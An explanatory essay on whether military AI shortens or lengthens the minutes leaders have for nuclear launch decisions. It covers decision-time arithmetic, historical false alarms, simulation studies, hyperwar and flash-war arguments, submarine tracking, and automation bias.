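# Does military AI dangerously shorten the time leaders have for nuclear decisions?

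## How many minutes a leader has, and how they are spent

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that leaders rely on to learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate that the American version includes more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. Responding to a missile attack is the most demanding task for NC3. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and a president who wants to fire back before it lands can use only part of that time.

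Some analysts expect military AI to further shorten the time leaders have to decide, by speeding up conventional war, exposing nuclear forces that now depend on hiding, and tempting governments to automate launch. Others, including commanders of US nuclear forces, expect software to assess warnings faster and so give leaders more time to think. Judging either claim requires knowing how many minutes a leader has and how they are spent. Most of the published figures are for the United States, and distances and chains of command differ elsewhere. India and Pakistan, for example, are neighbours, and both place their nuclear forces under collective bodies led by the prime minister.

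### From launch to order

The first sign of an attack would come either from satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines or from coastal radars that detect missiles fired from submarines, according to the National Park Service, which looks after a retired launch centre in South Dakota. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Some automation in early warning is therefore not new.

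The operators must determine whether the signal is real and, if it is, how large the attack is and where it is heading. A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, so independent confirmation of an ICBM launch arrives some minutes after the satellite's report. In the American system, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, makes this assessment and then alerts the president.

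According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president next joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. They can advise, but only the president can order a launch, and officers must then transmit and carry out the order. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, the briefing may last less than a minute, and the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) says that any president will probably have a shallow understanding of the system. If the attack kills the president first, getting a valid order from a successor will be very difficult.

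The order goes out as a coded message. In a Minuteman launch centre, the two-person crew would hear an alarm and then the message over a loudspeaker, check that it was authentic, and take two launch keys from a safe. The whole sequence took less than five minutes for the Minuteman II, an older model, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that a president cannot countermand the order once it has gone out, even after learning that the attack warning was false.

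### Launching on warning or waiting

Leaders are under pressure to decide quickly because land-based missiles sit in silos at locations an enemy knows, and a large enough attack could destroy many of them on the ground. Launch on warning, which many American writers call launch under attack, means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The alternative is riding out an attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. Waiting is a realistic option only for a government with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Specialists use the term strategic stability for a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first, even in a crisis.

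According to a 1968 history, published in part by the National Security Archive (2019), Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, considered firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, dates the formal posture to 1979.

*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that the United States no longer needs the option to launch on attack, because most deployed US warheads are on submarines at sea, where a first strike cannot reach them. More silo-based missiles might also survive than planners feared. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* reports a simulation by the analysts Montoya and Kemp in which at least 100 land-based missiles, and possibly 200, survived a Russian first strike. The article still defends the option, arguing that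 giving it up would weaken deterrence.

In the fullest official study of presidential decision time, which Congress ordered in 2018, Chambers, Warden and colleagues concluded that the ability to launch nuclear weapons promptly complicates an enemy's planning and is worth its risks (*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, 2019). They also recommended making the forces and their communications more survivable, so that a president would feel less need to launch promptly. Launch on warning is optional. Chambers and colleagues state that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information, and US policy guidance quoted in War on the Rocks likewise refers to retaining "the option of launching those forces promptly".

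### The sum

The decision window is what remains for the leader's own judgement once everything else has taken its share of the missile's flight:

decision window = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening and briefing + transmission and launch)

An ICBM's flight time, about 30 minutes, is the most certain of these numbers. Estimates of the time needed to launch missiles in response vary with what they include. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, allows two minutes for American ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for all the earlier steps. The War on the Rocks article allows five minutes, which leaves 25. A 1975 Project RAND report, among the National Security Archive's documents, gives about seven minutes, but it counts from the president's decision until the missiles have reached high altitude. That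 is arguably the more relevant number, since a missile that has just left its silo may still be vulnerable to the warheads arriving there.

Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, put the leader's share of the time at no more than 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017). Together with the five-minute launch sequence, this implies that detection, assessment, the conference and the briefing take about 15 minutes in total. Nobody has measured those 15 minutes, and the figure comes only from subtracting one estimate from another.

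A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast flies for much less time. The exact time depends on the distance and on how flat a path the missile takes. Outside analysts commonly assume 10 to 15 minutes, and the table uses 12 as a round figure.

| Minutes | ICBM | Submarine missile from close by |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 (assumed) |
| Transmission and launch | −5 | −5 |
| Left for everything else | 25 | 7 |
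| Detection, assessment, conference, briefing | −15 (implied) | −15 (if no faster) |
| Decision window | 10 | none |

In the second case, the steps before the decision take eight minutes longer than the time available. Officers would presumably shorten or skip some steps, but they would have to save nine or ten of the 15 minutes to give the president even one or two to decide. Missiles aimed at the silos would fly for longer because the silos are far inland. Washington is near the sea, and Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time.

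Having only minutes to decide is the extreme case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes that timelines may shrink to minutes under launch on warning, but that leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios. For example, a president might be considering a response to a single nuclear strike on an ally, or to a threat that has built up over a long conventional war. Chambers and colleagues treat windows of hours or a few days separately from windows of minutes. A tool that saves 90 seconds matters a great deal when leaders have minutes, but hardly at all when they have hours or days.

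### What "less time" can mean

People who say that a technology leaves leaders less time may have any of three things in mind.

One way leaders can lose time is if the missile flies faster, is launched from closer by, or is detected later, which leaves fewer minutes between the warning and impact.

Shorter decision time can also mean that less of the window is left for judgement. The flight time stays at 30 minutes, but contradictory data take longer to sort out, the conference starts late, or the briefing is so dense that the president spends the time trying to understand it. This is the kind of shortening that better software could plausibly reduce.

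The remaining meaning is use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire weapons early because they may soon be destroyed. A government that fears for its forces may feel this pressure even when no missile is in flight. Making the forces harder to destroy eases it. Processing warnings faster does not, because the pressure doesn't begin with a sensor warning.

Chambers and colleagues add a caution that applies to all three: relieving time pressure is not an end in itself. Bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload can also ruin a decision, even when leaders have plenty of time.

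### Four false alarms

The best-known evidence on how people spend the minutes comes from alarms that turned out to be false.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers convened a threat conference, missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without him on board. Meanwhile, the duty staff checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch. It took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that a test scenario had got into the live warning computers.

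On 3 June 1980, warning displays showed two submarine missiles, then some 200, and the counts kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own sensors showed nothing, and within minutes officers concluded from this and the inconsistent counts that the equipment was at fault. The Fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent warning messages to the command posts.

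Robert Gates, later US defense secretary, writes in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report hundreds of incoming missiles. The aide then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he got another call saying it was a false alarm. The hour fits the June alarm better than the November one, though writers often link the story to November.

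Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American ICBM and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had no quick way to check the warning against a second source, because ground radars could not yet have detected any missiles. Staff watching the satellite's optical images could not confirm a launch. After about five minutes Petrov reported a malfunction, because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He told the BBC in 2013 that he could be certain only some 23 minutes after the alarm, when nothing had landed. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Much of this account rests on Petrov's own word. He had no authority to launch anything, and his report was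 advice to the officers above him.

On 25 January 1995, a false alarm reached Russian President Boris Yeltsin. Russian radar operators had detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast with a profile like that of an American submarine missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on, and he conferred with military leaders while the radar tracked the rocket. After roughly eight minutes, the track showed it heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about whether Russia was ever near a launch.

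In both American cases, sensors that did not share the fault showed that there was no attack, and in 1995 watching a little longer showed the same. Petrov had only his reasoning about what a real attack would look like and his suspicion of the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would have pushed him to believe the warning. As far as the record shows, Yeltsin was the only leader whose time to decide ever began. In the other three cases, the minutes that mattered were those spent assessing the warning, before any leader had to choose.

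These four cases show that people have caught false warnings in five to ten minutes, but not how often people would fail to. An alarm that had ended in a nuclear launch would hardly have left the same kind of record, and governments may have kept other alarms secret. The cases also don't show what would have happened in 1979 if the test scenario had run during a real crisis.

### Fifteen minutes as president

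With so little history to go on, Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the US president. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino 2022) describes how an alarm sounds and an officer leads the participant to a secure room, where a digital clock counts down from 15 minutes. Early-warning systems report incoming missiles. Advisers present three retaliatory options, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

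Weiner and Kütt collected their data from September to December 2021. Their partner, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, reports that they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. In their abstract for one of the program's seminars, they describe one experiment and two controlled observations, and conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide in the rational way US policy assumes.

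Most participants fired. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian report, Kütt said that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, notes from a later podcast interview with Weiner, says two-thirds launched, even among people warned that the alarm might be false. A third of the participants is more than "very few", but Kütt was speaking of the participants up to that point, which may explain the difference. Riles also mentions seven minutes to decide, while other descriptions give 15. Possibly the longer figure covers the whole scenario and the shorter one the time left after the briefing.

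The two-thirds figure is hard to weigh because Riles gives neither the number of participants nor the split between students and professionals. None of them was a president, and all of them knew that nobody would die. More importantly for the question of time, all of them faced the same time limit, so the launch rate does not show how the limit affected their decisions. Testing that would require a comparable group to face the same scenario with an hour to decide. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and interviews in a public archive, where other researchers can look for further clues.

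The list of options also seems to matter, regardless of how much time a leader has. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports a separate survey experiment in which Weiner told some respondents explicitly that they could choose not to launch, and this group declined more often. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. Weiner thinks they had wanted to refuse all along but, under pressure, did not think to ask for an option nobody had offered. Weiner therefore wants advisers to present "do not launch" to a president as prominently as the strikes.

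## Ways AI could leave leaders less time

Some analysts expect AI to leave leaders less time indirectly, since it does not shorten a missile's flight. AI may speed up conventional war so much that a nuclear-armed government feels it must decide whether to use nuclear weapons before it has lost. It may also help an enemy find a country's hidden missiles and submarines, which would make that country's leaders afraid to wait.

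### Faster conventional war

In a 2017 article, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, described a coming "hyperwar". The American Security Project quotes them as defining it as a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which officers call the OODA loop. The side that completes the loop faster can act while its enemy is still responding to the previous move.

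Allen and Husain's case rests on competition. Sensors collect more than analysts can read, so armies hand the reading to software. Once software finds targets in seconds, human approval becomes the slowest step, and a commander who insists on it may lose to one who doesn't. Interviewed for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain expected the decision loop to shrink "to nothingness", with commanders supplying intent and machines conducting much of the war. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, Allen and Husain attribute hyperwar's speed in almost equal parts to faster intelligence analysis and to decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options while a human decides. Hyperwar therefore does not depend on robots that fire by themselves.

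Husain's company sells AI, and Allen sat on its board, but the pressure they describe is real. At least 30 countries operate defensive weapons such as Patriot and Aegis, which have automatic modes because missiles could arrive too fast for a crew to respond. However, Allen and Husain did not extend their argument to nuclear launch. Husain told C4ISRNET that humans choose whether to start hostilities, and the later article predicts that nuclear arsenals will give regional powers more freedom to fight "without crossing nuclear thresholds".

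In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces significantly reduced the time needed for targeting by using AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

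A strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. AI's role is disputed. Agahi presents the strike as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

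The war shows that AI can speed up conventional targeting, but it doesn't test the nuclear argument. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the reports describe software speeding up one side's strikes, not two automated forces reacting to each other.

### Flash war

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018), a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gave the best-known warning about two automated forces reacting to each other. He used the term "flash war" for the rapid, unintended escalation this could cause, modeling the idea on a stock-market crash.

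On 6 May 2010, a fund manager in Kansas set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes and dragged other markets down, until an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then recovered. Exchanges later cancelled tens of thousands of trades, and regulators added new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too quickly.

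War has no agreed equivalent of a circuit breaker. No authority can make both sides pause for five seconds, and nobody can undo a missile strike. According to Rodriguez's summary of a later interview, Scharre still wants militaries to devise their own circuit breakers and considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that armies move much more slowly than share prices. *Army of None* quotes Bradford Tousley, then an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, who said that even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. That gives people time to react. Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where exchanges take milliseconds. In a 2018 talk, Scharre largely agreed, saying that a flash war between physical forces was "probably not that plausible".

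Another example in the book shows that having time to react helps only if somebody is paying attention. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs that repriced the same biology book only once a day. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Following these rules, the programs raised the price by about 27 per cent a day, and it reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone intervened. At that rate, a book that starts at $50 takes about eight weeks to become that expensive.

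Heather Roff, a researcher whom Scharre interviewed, worries that something similar could happen between networks of weapons. If India and Pakistan both had autonomous border patrols that were linked to other systems and allowed to escalate in self-defence, a small incident could spread quickly. There is no public record of this happening between opposing forces. Militaries have lost control of individual drones, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but these incidents did not set off a chain of automated retaliation.

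### From a clash to nuclear use

James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) explains how a conventional clash could become nuclear. It opens with an imagined war between the United States and China that lasts less than two hours and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain exactly what happened. According to the review in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the AI in such a war may only be part of connected systems that combine in ways nobody foresaw, and it need not control any nuclear weapons.

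Johnson argues that the speed of AI leaves less time to calm a crisis, which makes misperception more dangerous. Strategists often describe escalation as a ladder, and Johnson argues that AI adds rungs and shortcuts, so one government may misjudge which rung the other is on. For example, a state might move its missile launchers to protect them, and its enemy might mistake this for preparation to fire. Disinformation can make the mistake worse. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of political or military leaders during a crisis. Johnson also considers "catalytic" war, in which an outsider uses such methods to provoke two nuclear powers into fighting. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes how the outsider's action could look like an imminent attack, and striking first could then seem the best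 option.

Each step is conceivable, but the full sequence has happened only in scenarios. Governments also misread each other before AI, so Johnson's argument depends on whether AI removes the time and contacts that have let them correct such mistakes.

AI safety researchers include similar dangers among catastrophic risks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the absence of great-power war during the Cold War partly to the rivals communicating and having hours to make decisions. It identifies shorter decision times as one of five factors that recur across routes to catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists autonomous weapons alongside biological and cyber risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race to build highly capable AI would speed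 up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. It cites Johnson repeatedly, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Does a fast war force a fast nuclear decision?

Suppose AI allows one army to defeat another in two days instead of two months. The losing government must consider nuclear use sooner, but it still has days rather than minutes to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, adds that nuclear-armed states already account for conventional defeat in their war plans. He concludes that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. A government whose nuclear forces are safe can wait to see how the conventional war ends.

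A country can't wait so easily if conventional attacks threaten its nuclear forces, its leaders or the systems that connect them. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) even more closely with conventional forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network makes integrating NC3 one of five priorities. An enemy that attacked a satellite or radar to weaken conventional forces might also damage the missile warning system. If a missile warning followed, officers would need longer to assess it, leaving the president less time to decide.

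Before any attack, a government that fears a sudden defeat might also adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders to fire if they lose contact with their leaders. Horowitz expects such fears to matter most in states that doubt their second-strike capability, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. These policies would shorten nuclear decisions, but governments choose whether to adopt them. Faster targeting has been seen in Iran, but there is no known case of a leader rushing a nuclear decision because of machine-speed combat.

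### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

The second way AI could leave leaders less time is by helping an enemy track the forces that make waiting possible. Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire missiles, survive by moving, and submarines survive by staying hidden underwater. An enemy that could track them all might hope to destroy them before they fired.

One sensor is rarely enough to find a launcher. A satellite photograph might show a suspicious vehicle, a radar satellite could image the site again at night or through cloud, and an intercepted radio signal might suggest that a missile unit is nearby. AI could compare these clues, discard ordinary trucks and direct a drone to the likeliest site. At sea, software could combine recordings from underwater microphones with models of how sound travels through water. Horowitz describes proposals for sensors in narrow passages,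 such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, that could warn of passing submarines. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, sought to collect ocean data and train software to track better than humans.

The main benefit would be less time between sightings. If a target can move in any direction at speed *v*, then after time *t* it could be anywhere within this area:

search area = π(*vt*)²

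A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres half an hour after it was last seen, although roads and terrain would narrow the search. A submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within nearly 150,000 square kilometres after a day. Halving the time between sightings cuts either area to a quarter.

Horowitz points out that after finding a launcher, an attacker must pass its location to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. The attacker must also destroy almost the whole force at about the same time. If a country has 50 launchers and an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. On average, five would survive to retaliate.

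The owner of the launchers may not find this reassuring, because it doesn't know how well its rival can track them. If it believes the chance of losing each launcher is 99 per cent, it will put the chance of losing them all at 61 per cent. In a crisis it might disperse them, put them on higher alert or fire first. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate mobile launchers or submarines reliably could increase the incentive to strike first. This use-or-lose pressure would be worst for a government that relies on its submarines surviving a first strike.

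Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reached a similar conclusion after workshops with nuclear and AI specialists at RAND, an American research organisation. Their report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), warned that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040, partly by making retaliatory forces easier to find. Even a modest improvement in tracking might make a state feel much less secure. The report relies on the participants' judgements rather than measurements of tracking ability, and they disagreed about how capable AI would become and how easily an enemy could fool it.

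In a study published in 2019 and 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also emphasised that states might react to capabilities they only believe a rival has. It found that AI could either strengthen or weaken strategic stability. SIPRI's 2025 update, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, gives more attention to AI outside nuclear forces, including surveillance and decision support.

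### Why hiding may still work

The ocean is the greatest obstacle to tracking submarines. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone that hears a submarine cannot easily report it in real time. The drone must also stay quiet and carry enough power for a long pursuit. Horowitz argues that even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors to monitor that AI, batteries and miniature electronics would all have to improve.

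Better algorithms could remove only some of these limits. They might recognise a faint sound that a human would miss, or work out where to search next, but they cannot recover a sound that never reached a sensor. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has since advanced very quickly, but that progress does not by itself give underwater drones larger batteries.

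Countries can also use AI to hide their nuclear forces. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI may help deception more than detection. A country could use it to plan movements that mislead an enemy's software, or to create false signals and decoys that look convincing to several sensors at once. The attacker would then have to decide which of many apparent launchers were real, and one mistake could leave the other side with missiles to retaliate. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, similarly argues that countermeasures could keep nuclear forces hidden even from AI much more capable than humans.

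Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" even if the fear were unjustified. Public evidence supports the early steps of the tracking route, in which militaries collect the data and software helps them identify targets. It does not show that any country continuously tracks another's entire force of mobile launchers or missile submarines, or that any leader has moved closer to nuclear use because of AI tracking.

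Deception could therefore preserve a second-strike capability without reassuring leaders. A government could hardly test its decoys against an enemy's secret software, so it would have to trust that they worked. The same techniques could also confuse its own view of the enemy's actions just when it needed to know whether an attack was coming.

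## Ways AI could give leaders more time, and what they would do with it

Commanders of US nuclear forces have made the best-known case that AI would give leaders more time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a military intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space". He added that AI must never make the decisions itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

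Cotton gave an example a month later in a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If a president wanted something done, Cotton said, he himself might now have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how. He would rather ask for a couple of minutes and come back with options (CSIS transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3*, 2024). Admiral Richard Correll, who took command in December 2025, has continued the argument, saying he wants "data advantage, for decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. His command is also setting up an alliance with companies and universities to develop technology for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*.

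### What the software would do

AI could speed up several steps between a missile launch and a president's decision. It could sort satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can read them, and reject false tracks. Agahi describes how Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or flag sensor readings that suggest a malfunction.

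AI might save time after the decision too. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a symposium that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised.

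The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for software to combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports on space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents it as a tool for missile defence. DIU's call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), requires new data to be on screen or searchable within five seconds, preferably two. Alerts, which could go to an analyst or start an automated process, must carry confidence scores and show where the data came from.

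Most of these uses are still only planned. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some work continues, such as on NC3 cybersecurity. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement a year earlier that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled tools to support leaders' decisions. Perhaps the two men disagree about what counts as part of the nuclear system.

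### How many minutes it could save

By the estimates used earlier, a president would have about 10 minutes to decide how to respond to an ICBM attack. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the president would have no time to decide, because the steps before the decision take eight minutes longer than the time available. The table shows how much time the president would have if AI shortened those steps. The time savings are hypothetical because nobody has published a measurement.

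| Minutes saved before the decision | Decision window, ICBM | Decision window, submarine missile from close by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 3 | 13 | none |
| 5 | 15 | none |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |

Saving five minutes would give a president 50% more time in an ICBM attack, but no time in a submarine attack, where the president would start eight minutes short. Saving ten minutes would mean cutting a 15-minute process to five, and software can't shorten all of it. Radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, and the president still has to get to a secure line and listen to the briefing.

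The time saved is also lost if people spend it checking the software. If a program gives its answer four minutes sooner but officers spend four minutes finding out why it gave that answer, the president gets no extra time. DIU's five-second figure measures how soon data become available, and a person may need much longer to decide whether to believe them.

The couple of hours that Cotton mentions saving is longer than a missile's 30-minute flight, so it would help only in a slower crisis. The president could then ask for an option nobody had prepared, reject it and ask for another the same afternoon.

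In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that spotting a launch faster could "buy back time" for the leader. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning, and suggests that extra minutes would allow more deliberate reasoning. They would also allow more evidence to arrive. In 1995, about eight minutes of radar tracking showed that the Norwegian rocket was heading away from Russia. But a leader might equally spend them comparing retaliatory strikes, without asking whether the warning was true.

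### Why an alarm is hard to believe

In a debate with Scharre, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro defended the use of AI in NC3, arguing that if software can recognise a missile and work out its path any faster, the United States should use it. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Scharre replied that there is no training data for nuclear war and that he would expect an AI system to fail in exactly that kind of crisis.

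They were partly talking about different tasks. Software can learn to recognize a launch from real missile tests and space launches, but a program that judges whether a launch is a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulations, because there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack. Scharre also said that AI cannot adapt to situations unlike its training data. AI models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, which weakens that objection, but developers still have no real attacks to test their software on.

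Even very accurate software would struggle with how rare attacks are. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, and both are small, then:

chance that an alarm is real ≈ *a* / (*a* + *f*)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
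|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Ordinary day, better software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis, original software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis that also causes more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

In the first row, there would be one attack and 100 false alarms in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Software that removed nine out of ten false alarms would be a great technical success, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. The crisis changes the odds much more than the software does, because the same signal goes from almost certainly false to probably real.

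The last row matters because the software could be least reliable in a crisis, when officers would have the most reason to believe it. False alarms may well become more common then, because both sides move forces in unusual ways and an enemy may jam or deceive sensors.

So the answer depends heavily on *a*, which no sensor measures. Someone has to judge what the other government wants, what it fears and whether it thinks war has already begun. Petrov made such a judgement in 1983 when he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a threat. A language model could read diplomatic cables and reports of troop movements and estimate *a*. But if it put the chance of attack at one in 1,000 and the true figure was one in 100,000,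 the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

Independent checks would help more than a single better program. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) notes that the United States already looks for confirmation of an attack from two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, and asks whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. With the invented numbers, if each system gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would give one on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both on an ordinary day would then be about 99 per cent likely to be real. That result depends entirely on the errors being unrelated, and two programs trained on similar simulations of an attack could easily make the same mistake. Requiring both to agree would also make it easier to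 miss a real attack.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Depp and Scharre support AI in early warning, provided that people keep using their own judgement. Small design choices could affect whether they do. A program that detects a missile being fuelled could report "fueling", which describes what it detected and might lead an analyst to look for more information, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that might be wrong. Depp and Scharre also ask whether operators should see the raw data or only the program's result. More raw data would make errors easier to catch, but reading it would take some of the time the program saved.

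Experiments suggest that having a person check a machine is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. This effect, called automation bias, appeared even though the aid only gave advice.

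Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, which made automation bias more likely. Horowitz therefore recommends training for everyone who relies on such software, from warning operators to senior policymakers. Training is much easier to arrange for an officer who works with the system every day than for a president, who may first encounter it during an attack.

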